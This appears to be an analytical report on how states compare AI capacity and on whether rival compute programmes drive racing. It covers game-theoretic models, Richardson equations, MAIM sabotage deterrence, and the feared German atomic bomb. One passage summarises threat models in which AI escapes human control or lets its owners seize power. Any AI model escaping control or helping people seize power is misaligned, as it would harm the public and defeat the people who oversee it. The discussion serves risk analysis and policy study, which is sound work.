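# How states compare AI capacity, and how national compute programmes affect rivals' decisions to keep building

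## What states compare when they compare AI capacity

A country's AI capacity is its ability to build, run and use advanced artificial intelligence. Governments compare their own capacity with that of rivals, and they watch the comparison between the United States and China most closely. That comparison usually centres on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. A government that thinks a rival is still building such models may decide to spend more on its own. If it thinks the rival has stopped, it may feel free to hold steady or slow down. The reliability of these judgments depends on what inputs a model requires, because those inputs are much of what an outsider can observe.

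### How a model gets built

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a computer adjusts step by step until the model does well on its training examples. Training and running models requires compute, the processing capacity supplied by AI chips. These are processors specialised for this work, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend. Developers install them by the tens of thousands in data centres, which provide electricity, cooling and fast connections between the chips.

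The basic unit of AI capacity is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer. Engineers describe a training run by its total FLOP and a chip by its FLOP per second. An H100 chip performs about 10^15 FLOP per second at the precision common in training, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP in a day. The largest run in the 2025 data used in *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026), a paper from the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories, took 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A hundred thousand H100s would need 58 days to complete it at full speed, and nearly five months if they averaged 40% of full speed. Clancy and Naugle assume 4 × 10^15 FLOP per second for each H100, a figure that fits lower-precision arithmetic, so their totals are about four times as high as they would be at 10^15.

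Different stages of AI development need different inputs, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). Developers first collect data, much of it from the internet, and remove duplicates and harmful material. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples through the model for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In post-training, they refine the model using people's feedback on its answers and rewards for correct solutions to problems they can check, such as mathematics and code. Post-training uses less compute than pre-training but takes a great deal of human labour. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

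Inference means running a trained model for users. One answer takes little computation compared with a training run, but the total grows with the number of users, and "reasoning" systems add to it by generating intermediate steps before they answer. Many chips can handle both training and inference, so a data centre that looks busy from outside could be training the next frontier model or serving customers of an old one.

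No input makes up for the lack of another. In Clancy and Naugle's model, which is built around this point, a state with plenty of chips stalls when it runs short of electricity, cooling water or skilled staff, and each shortage takes a different time to fix. One input is also an unreliable measure of another. According to figures they take from the research organisation Epoch AI, an Alibaba site at Zhangbei in China drew 474 megawatts for the equivalent of about 168,000 H100s, while xAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee drew 279 megawatts for about 281,000. Ranking the two sites by power would put the one with less computing capacity first.

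A developer can also get a strong model without most of this. One way is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Some researchers have done it with as few as 1,000 examples, Bengio and colleagues report. They add that distillation cannot push the frontier forward by itself, because it needs a stronger model to copy from, but that it can spread advanced capabilities quickly, even from models whose weights are private. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, spread capability more directly. Both allow fast-following, which means progressing more cheaply by using a leader's outputs, published ideas, data or proven methods. A state with modest compute may therefore have a good model, and a leader's continued building may help its followers keep up.

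### Four ways of being ahead

A state can be ahead in its capacity to build frontier models, the quality of its best model, the use of AI across its economy, or its military use of AI. It can lead in one of these and trail in another, so officials who say only that their country is ahead do not specify which they mean.

Capacity to build covers the inputs just described, of which analysts count compute most often. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that, since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. These shares are only a rough measure of the ability to build a frontier model. Most AI compute probably does not go to the leading developers, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, a 2026 paper that compares national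 AI ecosystems, warns against treating a public supercomputer as equivalent to a private training cluster. It also avoids adding documented facilities and commitments into national totals. A company based in one country may also build its data centres in another, so the location of compute does not always show who owns it.

Tests try to measure the quality of the best model. The capability gap is the distance between two countries' best models, which analysts express as a difference in scores or as the number of months one country is behind. Estimates of how far China was behind in mid-2026 ranged from about three to seven months. These comparisons include only models that testers can access, so they leave out those that a company uses only internally. Test results also tend to overstate how useful a model is in real work, a problem that Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap".

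Countries rank quite differently on AI use than on capacity to build AI. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the quarter. The United Arab Emirates came first with 70.1%. The United States, which has most of the world's AI compute, came 21st with 31.3%. Microsoft bases these estimates on data on its own products, adjusted for differences in device markets, internet access and population, and concedes that no single metric is perfect. The measure also counts someone who tried a chatbot once the same as someone who works with one all day.

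Military use is the hardest of the four to observe. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, argues that a lead of a few months in models means little on the battlefield because armed forces take years to absorb AI. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official quoted in the article, says that once models are good enough, the advantage goes to whoever deploys them faster and connects them better to operational data and command systems. His view is plausible, but it rests on experience, and the article gives no measurements to support it. If he is right, a state with weaker models could still gain more military advantage from AI than a rival with better ones.

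Other analysts use different categories. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) compares China and the United States on computing infrastructure, models and algorithms, scientific output, and commercial application. It has no category for the armed forces, so readers could get a fair picture of the two economies but learn nothing about the military balance.

### Sovereign AI and national compute programmes

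Governments also care how much of their AI they control. A national compute programme is a state plan to fund, direct or secure AI chips, data centres or power for national use. Its aim is often sovereign AI, meaning AI whose chips, data centres, models or operation the state itself controls. The degree of control varies between programmes.

Clancy and Naugle define AI sovereignty as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI technologies, and they propose two measures of it, each ranging from 0 to 1. The first divides the compute the nation controls by all the compute available to it. The second, calculated for each generation of models, divides the number of frontier models the nation controls by the number available to it. They measure national power in AI separately, combining the total compute for running AI, in zettaFLOPS (10^21 FLOP per second), with counts of frontier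 models in the latest generation, the last three generations, and all generations.

Sovereignty on this definition is a share, while power is largely a total, so the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a country has 20 zettaFLOPS of compute and controls 12 of them, which gives it a compute sovereignty of 0.6. If foreign suppliers cut off the other 8, its sovereignty rises to 1 even though it has lost two-fifths of its compute. A rival that tracked only sovereignty would think the country was getting stronger. Clancy and Naugle call their measures notional and their model preliminary, and they have not yet turned it into a simulation that could be checked against data.

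It is also unclear what counts as controlled. In March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. The sites stood on Emirati soil but belonged to an American company. Calculating the fraction requires a yes-or-no answer on whether their compute was sovereign for the Emirates, and there is no obvious one. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) handles such cases better by separating legal sovereignty, meaning formal control over ownership, jurisdiction and access, from operational sovereignty, meaning the ability to observe, decide and act across the whole system. It predicts that most deployments will achieve only part of either. The supply chain supports this view, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

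Some definitions include more than technology. *Sovereign AI* (2025) names four pillars, which are data, compute, models and norms, so it counts a country's ability to set its own rules as well as its hardware. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) describes sovereignty as a range from full domestic control to managed interdependence with foreign providers, and its test is whether a state can govern important AI systems under its own law. By that standard, a country could rent much of its compute abroad and still be fairly sovereign, but it would score low on Clancy and Naugle's definition, which comes from a blog post by Nvidia. Nvidia sells the chips that sovereign AI requires, and *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) identifies the company as one of the earliest and main promoters of the idea. This does not make the definition wrong, but Nvidia has a commercial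 reason to prefer one that counts buying hardware as progress.

### From observation to decision

The claim that rivals' programmes drive one another can be set out in four steps:

1. A state observes a rival's chips, data centres, models, budgets and statements.
2. It estimates whether the rival is still building frontier models, and how fast.
3. It forms an expectation of what the rival will do next, including what the rival would do if the state itself slowed down.
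4. It expands its own effort, holds it at its present level, or restrains it.

Restraint can mean pacing, which is deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capability without stopping it. A state may also try to hinder a rival's effort, for instance through export controls, which are legal limits on selling AI chips, chipmaking tools or related services to named countries.

Clancy and Naugle draw a version of this sequence as a loop. A rival's growing AI power makes a state feel more threatened, so the state puts more electricity, water and workers into AI, and the rival, which the model treats the same way, responds in kind. This resembles what international relations scholars call a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and prompt it to take similar steps. The loop is a hypothesis, and it makes the last step look more automatic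 than it is, because the same estimate can support different decisions. In May 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said Washington could hold useful talks on AI with Beijing "because we are in the lead". Another official could see the same lead as a reason to press on while it lasts.

Poor data can make comparisons of AI capacity inaccurate. Federal Reserve (2026) staff treat their figures for Chinese compute as a lower bound, because coverage is limited and the country's infrastructure data are opaque. The chip counts in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* leave out smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI elsewhere estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, and the median of 660,000 would be roughly a third of all Chinese compute. Models that companies keep internal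 are harder to count than chips, so a year with few releases is weak evidence that a developer has stopped building them.

Even with perfect data, a state could misread a rival's intentions. The Cipher Brief reported that by mid-2026 the US Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but no chips had arrived. Washington might take this as a sign that China had lost interest in building. According to the article, Beijing was steering its companies away from the purchases to support Chinese chipmakers, which is what a government would do if it meant to build for a long time. Declared ambitions are of limited help, because a state can want to lead the world in AI by 2030 and still be willing to slow down next year if its rival does.

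China's decision on the H200 also shows a domestic motive, and such motives can make a state's choice entirely independent of a rival's programme. India's national AI programme, worth about $1.14 billion, funds tools in the country's many languages, among other things, and India would have reason to build these even without a race. In the United States, private companies do most of the building. Five American companies held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and they have customers to serve whatever China does. "Chinese compute" is mostly corporate too. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses the term for chips sold to companies based in China, without implying state ownership. Evidence that two countries expanded at the same time is therefore not enough to show that a rival's programme changed a decision. There must also be some reason to think that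 the state would have chosen differently if it had believed the rival was not expanding.

No single kind of evidence covers all four steps. Chip counts, customs records, satellite images and tests of models are evidence of what a state can observe. Official assessments record the estimate a government reached, or the part it chose to publish. State plans, opinion surveys and strategy games, in which people play the part of governments, give only indirect evidence of expectations. Budgets, export controls and public statements document decisions, but a leader who wants to expand anyway has a strong incentive to cite the rival as the reason. Formal models derive what a state would do from assumed beliefs and aims. Only historical cases might let scholars follow the whole sequence, because archives on both sides may show what a government believed about its rival and what the rival was actually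 doing.

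## Models of the choice to keep building

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is the simplest way to work out when a rival's programme should change a state's decision. Suppose two states must each decide, without knowing the other's decision, whether to restrain their work on frontier models or keep building. The table gives made-up payoffs, with the first state's number first.

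| | Rival restrains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **State builds** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each state prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome. Winning a lead ranks second because, although a lead is valuable, rushing to get it is risky and expensive. The worst outcome is to hold back while the rival builds.

Let p be the state's estimate of the probability that its rival will choose restraint. Restraint yields 4 if the rival also chooses restraint and 0 if the rival builds, so its average payoff is 4p. Building yields 3 if the rival chooses restraint and 2 if the rival builds, so its average payoff is 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. Restraint is the better choice when 4p > 2 + p, or p > 2/3.

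A rival's announcement of a national compute programme can lead the state to build by lowering p. Before the announcement, the state put p at 0.75, so restraint was worth 3 and building 2.75. If it then lowers p to 0.6, restraint is worth 2.4 and building 2.6, so the state builds, even though its own aims have not changed and the rival may want the chips for something harmless. The size of the fall matters less than whether it takes p below the level at which building becomes worth more than restraint. An equally large fall from 0.95 to 0.8 changes nothing, nor does one from 0.5 to 0.35, because a state at 0.5 was already building.

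The rival makes the same calculation. If the state thinks that its rival puts the chance of the state's restraint at only 0.6, it should expect the rival to build, and its own p, the chance it gives to the rival's restraint, drops towards zero. Two governments that both prefer mutual restraint can therefore both decide to build. Game theorists call this an assurance game or stag hunt. It has two equilibria, meaning pairs of choices that neither side gains by changing alone. In one both states restrain, and in the other both build.

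If the payoff from building alone rises from 3 to 5, building is worth 5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 3p. Restraint is worth more only if 4p > 2 + 3p, or p > 2, which is impossible for a probability. Even a state that was certain of its rival's restraint would build, because 5 is more than 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by building, whatever the other does, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 4. If T is the payoff from building alone, the threshold for p is 2/(6 − T). It is 0.8 when T is 3.5 and reaches 1 when T is 4, and for any higher T no probability makes restraint the better choice.

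### Which game the states are playing

The dispute over which game applies matters more than the calculations within either, because the game determines whether information about a rival can change a government's decision. In the assurance game, a good estimate of the rival's plans is very valuable because it settles whether to build. In the prisoner's dilemma, a government would build even if it knew those plans in full, so only a change in the payoffs, such as an agreement with penalties, could lead it to hold back.

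*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the competition as a prisoner's dilemma. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start from the same game but try to show that states do not face it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of cognitive work. They define a state as racing if its main aim in AI development is to reach AGI before others. Their opponents believe that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. The table compares their three successive versions of the payoffs with the two games above.

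| Version | Both restrain | Build alone | Both build | Restrain alone | Restraint pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First game above | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Second game above | 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 | never |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum: the case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | never |
| The same, with more weight on the risks | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | never |
| The same, with a smaller prize as well | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | never (a tie at p = 1) |

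They argue for lowering the payoff when both sides build because a race makes several disasters more likely. AI could escape human control. Its owners could use it to seize power, or a frightened rival could start a war to stop them. Rapid change could overwhelm institutions, or people could hand over more and more decisions to AI until they no longer governed themselves. Technical work on making AI do what its designers intend addresses only the danger of escape, and a race leaves less time for that work. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it.

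Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign a lower payoff to building alone because a state might need a wide lead to dominate its rivals, and wide leads are difficult to keep. Followers can distil the leader's models or steal their weights. They report that AI companies' security is usually estimated at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, where level 5 means being able to hold off the best-resourced states. They concede that security could improve, and that AI which speeds up its own development could stretch a lead. They reply that such AI would also make the leader more likely to lose control of it, in which case the lead would be no use to the state.

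These are good reasons to doubt the size of the prize, but they do not show that a state would do better by holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, meaning the one that does better whatever the rival does. In the last row of the table, however, racing never does worse than restraint, and it does better if there is any chance that the rival races. A state that relied on those payoffs would race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into the numbers beyond their order, but this result depends only on the order. Restraint could be the better choice only if building alone were worth less than mutual restraint, and their arguments lower the value of building alone without showing that it falls below that of mutual restraint.

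In a prisoner's dilemma, lowering the payoff when both build changes a state's best choice only if it falls below the payoff from restraining alone. It might fall that far, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention in a footnote that human extinction could be much worse than a rival's victory. If −1 replaces 1 in the fourth row, restraint is worth 3p and building 5p − 1, so restraint pays when p is below one half. This is the game of chicken, in which a state has more reason to hold back when its rival is more likely to build. The same compute programme that leads a state to build in an assurance game would lead it to hold back here, so even the direction of the response depends on how bad leaders think a race would be.

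Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite a warning by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a lead makes safety easier, because a country well ahead could use part of its lead to get safety right and then negotiate from strength. Rendall and colleagues answer that this requires China not to react as the United States pulls ahead, and Washington to use its lead for safety. Aschenbrenner's plan is coherent, but both conditions are doubtful.

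There is little direct evidence on the payoffs. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. He said, "I think so." Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Both answers fit an assurance game, but both men were speaking in public and neither decides for a state.

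Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's better argument is that a rival's choice depends partly on the state's own. A state that holds back gives its rival less to fear and less reason to think restraint is hopeless. Suppose the rival restrains with probability 0.8 if it sees the state restrain, and 0.4 if it sees the state race. With the payoffs in the last row, restraint is worth 3 × 0.8 = 2.4, and racing is worth 3 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.6 = 1.8. If the rival's response is strong enough, restraint can be the better choice even in the original prisoner's dilemma. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, restraint is worth 2.7 there and racing 2.4. These results require the rival to see the state's choice and respond to it, which the simple game rules out.

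### Spirals

Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, wrote the classic account of the security dilemma in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). In a security dilemma, states can arm against each other and end up no safer, even though none of them wanted to attack. Jervis used the stag hunt, with payoffs in the same order as in the first table, and argued that the difficulty of escaping the dilemma depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether states can tell each other's defensive preparations from offensive ones. Where attack has the advantage and the preparations look alike, even peaceful states have good reason to fear each other.

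It is hard to tell peaceful AI preparations from hostile ones, because the same data centre can train a model for hospitals or one for cyberattacks. AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, as Rendall and colleagues point out, and tests of its capabilities are imprecise. Two governments could look at the same evidence and disagree about who is ahead, or each conclude that it would win a confrontation. It is less clear whether AI favours attack. Some analysts think it could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, which would put a nuclear deterrent in danger, while the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures would defeat such attempts. Even a false belief that AI could find these weapons might cause much of the same harm, because a government that thought its deterrent was about to fail would be quick to use force in a crisis.

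In a security dilemma, neither side wants to dominate the other. If one side does, policies suited to a security dilemma, such as reassurance, become dangerous because that side can exploit them. Chip orders may not distinguish the two cases, since a state acting out of fear may order the same chips as one seeking dominance.

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician and pacifist, had already put arms races into equations between the world wars. Let x and y be the sizes of two states' AI programmes, where he had armaments:

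dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the programmes grow. The coefficients k and l measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's programme, while a and b measure how much a state's own programme slows its further growth, mostly through cost. The terms g and h represent motives unrelated to the size of the rival's programme. Richardson had grievances in mind, but for AI these motives could also be customers, public services or prestige.

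Both growth rates are zero at x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl) and y = (ah + lg)/(ab − kl). The programmes settle there only if ab > kl, meaning that drag outweighs reaction. With a = b = 1, k = l = 0.5 and g = h = 1, each programme settles at 1.5/0.75 = 2. If the states ignored each other, each would settle at 1, so the rivalry accounts for half of what they build. If k and l rise to 1.2, kl becomes 1.44 while ab stays at 1, and the programmes never settle. Starting from zero, each reaches about 32 after ten units of time and is still accelerating.

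Richardson let each state react to the other's true level, but governments have only estimates, and large enough overestimates on both sides can turn a stable rivalry into an endless one. If each state in the stable case overestimates the other's programme by half, the reaction coefficients work as if they were 0.75 instead of 0.5, and each programme settles at 4 instead of 2. If each state thinks the other's programme is double its true size, the coefficients work as if they were 1, kl no longer exceeds ab, and growth never stops.

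The equations also help explain why two countries expanding together is weak evidence of rivalry. Two states with no interest in each other, where k = l = 0 and g = h = 2, also settle at 2, so an observer could not tell them from the rivals by their programmes' size. The difference would appear only if one state gave up its programme, because a rival would then shrink its own to 1 while an uninterested state would stay at 2. Richardson fitted his equations to European military spending before 1914, but many explanations can fit a few years of budgets. The states in his model also react to the rival's current level by a fixed rule, without considering what the rival would do if they stopped.

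Clancy and Naugle's model of rivalry has many more parts than Richardson's, which combines all domestic limits on growth into one constant. Their model is a causal-loop diagram, a chart of arrows showing which quantities push others up or down, and it has no coefficients. When an input runs short, the shortage prompts investment in new capacity, but if that capacity arrives too late, the shortage ends the demand. They expect growth to follow an S-curve, fast at first and then slower as domestic limits take hold, with foreign supplies delaying the slowdown.

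Unlike Richardson's states, theirs can also damage the rival's programme instead of adding to their own. They might use cyberattacks, economic pressure or strikes on data centres. Nobody has put strengths on the diagram's arrows, and it has no equivalent of Richardson's ab > kl, so we can't use it to predict which of these a frightened state would choose or whether the spiral would ever stop. The model is still qualitative and untested, so it is mainly useful as a list of what a testable model would have to include.

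### Does it help to know more about a rival?

Accurate information can intensify a race, according to an early and well-known model, even if overestimates also feed one. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Chance fixes each team's capability, and each team chooses once how much safety to keep, from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus the winner's safety level. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success somewhere in between, nearer to 0 the greater the enmity between the teams.

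In an example with two teams, each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and 1, and enmity is so great that each values its rival's success at 0. If neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, each balances safety against the chance of losing and chooses a safety level of 0.5, so disaster follows half the time. If everyone knows both capabilities, the weaker team can try to win by cutting safety until it has made up the gap. The stronger team can block this only by cutting its own safety down to the size of its lead, so teams that know they are nearly level cut safety the most. The average gap between two random numbers from 0 to 1 is a third, so the stronger team's safety averages a third and the risk of disaster rises to two-thirds.

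This result depends on the assumption that even the smallest lead decides the winner. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager dropped that assumption in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), where the weaker performer sometimes wins. They compared races in which states know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. States that find they are far apart can be more careful, while states that find they are close have more reason to take safety risks. Races were often safer when states knew everyone's capability than when they knew only their own, except when small leads were nearly decisive and the states were well matched. Officials describe those exceptional conditions when they call AI winner-takes-all and say the United States and China are neck and neck.

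In both of these models, the players learn how capable a rival is but never whether it is still building. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) addresses that question with a model in which two firms advance a technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is advancing, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently wipe out both firms' profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that the players could also be states, such as the United States and China.

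When each firm sees immediately what the other does, neither goes past the point where pulling ahead of a stopped rival is no longer worth the added risk. A firm can safely stop there because its rival will see it stop and then want to stop too. With a delay, a firm that stops first falls behind while its rival, not yet knowing, moves ahead and prolongs the danger. If the delay is too long, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster strikes, though equilibria in which they stop can also exist. If the delay is short enough, the firms stop in every equilibrium, and their average overshoot shrinks to zero as the delay does.

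In one of the model's numerical examples, the switch comes at an average delay of 15 units of time. Governments can't use that figure because the unit isn't tied to weeks or months. The example also assumes an extreme 63% chance of disaster in each unit of racing. Such a long delay is tolerable partly because of this danger. The more a race threatens both sides, the longer a firm that has stopped can wait for its rival to notice.

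Faster detection can also do harm when each firm suspects that the other may never stop. The two could agree to stop on the same date, but each would be tempted to continue until it had confirmed that the other had stopped, and faster detection strengthens that temptation by shortening the wait. In the same example, suppose a firm puts the chance that its rival would ever stop at about 8%. An agreement to stop together can hold if the average detection delay is longer than about 2.3 units. If the delay is between about 0.56 and 2.3 units, the agreement collapses and only racing is left. If the delay is shorter than that, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a willing rival would follow almost at once. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore leave two distrustful states worse off than no improvement.

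A permanent stop is an odd thing to ask of a state. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead lets each side choose any speed and change it at any time, which is much closer to pacing. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than the top speed of development, and there is danger whenever the leading AI is ahead of it. If that danger is low, the players race. If it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and always racing is not. In between, both are equilibria, as restraint and building are in the assurance game.

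The lower boundary is (1 − g)(α − β) and the upper boundary is (1 − g)α, both measured as a rate of disaster per unit of time. Here α is the rate at which a player's own progress raises its profits, β is the rate at which the rival's progress lowers them, and g is the speed of safety research as a share of top speed. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If g rises to 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so pacing becomes possible at much lower rates of disaster. A government that wanted pacing could therefore get closer to it by funding safety research, without any agreement with its rival.

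Fudenberg and Koh then assume that each side's work stays hidden until it is deployed, as AI companies' internal models do. A side that secretly speeds up gains a head start before anyone can respond. If safety research moves at half of top speed, a six-month lag between internal and visible capability gives that side a head start equal to three months' work at full speed. In the middle range of danger, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. Above that range pacing can survive any lag, and below it no lag is short enough. With the values above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant disaster rate of 0.9, their formula puts the longest workable lag at about 0.61 units of time. At a disaster rate of 0.7, it falls to about 0.20.

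The four papers disagree mainly because their players learn different things and can respond in different ways. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's teams learn each other's capability and then choose once. They have no way to reward a careful rival, so the knowledge gives two close teams a reason to hurry. Fudenberg and Koh's players learn about behaviour and can respond to it, which makes restraint worth offering. The kind of transparency therefore matters for governments. A count of a rival's chips is information about capability, and might speed up the race between close rivals. Prompt evidence that a rival has halted or slowed its training is information about behaviour, and could support restraint. That evidence would have to be good, because in *Racing to Ruin* news of a stop is never false and the stop is never reversed, whereas a state can switch its data centres back on.

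### Deterrence by sabotage

A state could threaten to wreck a rival's AI project instead of reassuring the rival. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They named their scheme mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear strategy of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state would not bid for dominance through AI because it would expect its rivals to stop it, first by covert sabotage, then by open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by physical strikes on its data centres. They think the leading AI powers are already in roughly this position.

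The threat of sabotage makes building alone less attractive. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, building alone is worth 5. If a wrecked project is worth 1 and the chance of successful sabotage is q, the expected value of building alone is 5(1 − q) + q = 5 − 4q. Once q is above a quarter, this is less than the 4 that mutual restraint is worth, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. At q = 0.5, building alone is worth 3, which gives the same payoffs as the first game and the same threshold of 2/3. In this model, a moderately reliable threat can make restraint rational, which no estimate of the rival's intentions could do alone.

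Critics doubt that q would stay high. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that better algorithms and chips steadily reduce the need for huge data centres, and that developers may learn to spread training over many sites. Sabotage could delay frontier AI but probably not hold it back permanently. Well-funded projects will also get better at resisting cyberattacks and spies, perhaps with the help of AI. If covert sabotage stops working, only missile strikes remain as a threat. A government might then fire on a hidden site because it wrongly believed its rival was training a dangerous model there, and the two countries most likely to be in this position both have nuclear weapons.

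Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over something as apparently harmless as a data centre. If the target's leaders agree, the threat won't deter them. Rendall and colleagues add that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a state might take that risk again if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. But a threat that becomes believable only at that stage might come too late to deter. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute accepted the aim and asked what would have to change for MAIM to meet the conditions for deterrence. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney replied more bluntly in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

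Another objection is that MAIM depends on shared beliefs. Each side has to think that the other regards a bid for superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) as intolerable and would act to stop it. Leaders who see superintelligence as science fiction would not realise they were under threat. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still do not reject MAIM, because an AI race also risks nuclear escalation, they cannot say which risk is greater, and a delay might give researchers and governments time to prepare. Their verdict seems fair, though it gives governments little guidance on whether to make the threat.

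Models cannot supply the real payoffs and beliefs that would settle these disputes. Nobody has measured how much leaders in Washington or Beijing value a lead in AI, how likely they think a disaster is, or what they expect the other side to do. We cannot infer these from behaviour either, since two states that both keep building could be in a prisoner's dilemma or in an assurance game where neither trusts the other to stop. Telling the two apart would take records of what each government believed when it decided, and most of those records are still secret for AI.

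## Earlier rivalries driven by estimates of an opponent's programme

Many of these records are now open for older rivalries. In four twentieth-century cases, governments started or expanded costly programmes at least partly because of what they thought another state was building.

### The feared German bomb

Physicists who had fled Nazi Europe feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first. One of them, Leo Szilard, had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for years. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt to urge American work on a bomb. According to Houghton's University of Maryland dissertation, American intelligence came to believe that the German project was well ahead.

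American fears of a German atomic bomb rested on little evidence. German chemists had been the first to split the uranium atom, and Germany still had excellent physicists. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the American project's Chicago laboratory, warned that German bombs might fall in 1943, a year before American ones would be ready. He had seen no intelligence on Germany and assumed that the Germans knew what the Americans knew and might have started sooner.

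That summer the United States moved from research to production, and in its peak year the Manhattan Project took 0.4% of national output. In the same month as Compton's warning, Germany chose to continue with small-scale reactor research instead. Its armaments minister, Albert Speer, and its physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and other weapons needed the materials and workers. They also misjudged their rival, thinking it very unlikely that anyone else would succeed.

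The Allies learned only gradually that Germany had no bomb. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German work would not lead to one, because it could easily track the leading physicist, Werner Heisenberg, and saw no sign of the industry a bomb would require. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not accept this as final while any definite doubt remained. In November 1944 Alsos, a mission that searched captured laboratories, found German papers in Strasbourg. Its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, wanted more confirmation at the time. Years later he called the papers "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no bomb, as quoted in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*.

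Groves's caution makes sense if being wrong would have been disastrous. In the first payoff table of the previous section, a state should restrain itself if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above two-thirds. If the payoff for restraining alone falls from 0 to −20, that threshold rises to about 96%. British intelligence could have been fairly sure of its conclusion and still fallen short of that threshold.

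Even so, the final proof changed little. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, was the only scientist to leave because he thought the project had lost its purpose. The United States was still at war with Japan, and officials had discussed using the bomb there as early as June 1943, before they lost their original reason for the programme.

Haydn Belfield (*Are you really in a race?*, 2022) argues that the scientists' advocacy brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade, since the spending they required would have been hard to justify in peacetime. This is plausible but impossible to check. He accepts that the scientists were arguably right to act on what they knew in 1939. His criticism is stronger for the later years, when the work continued despite better information.

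### The missile gap

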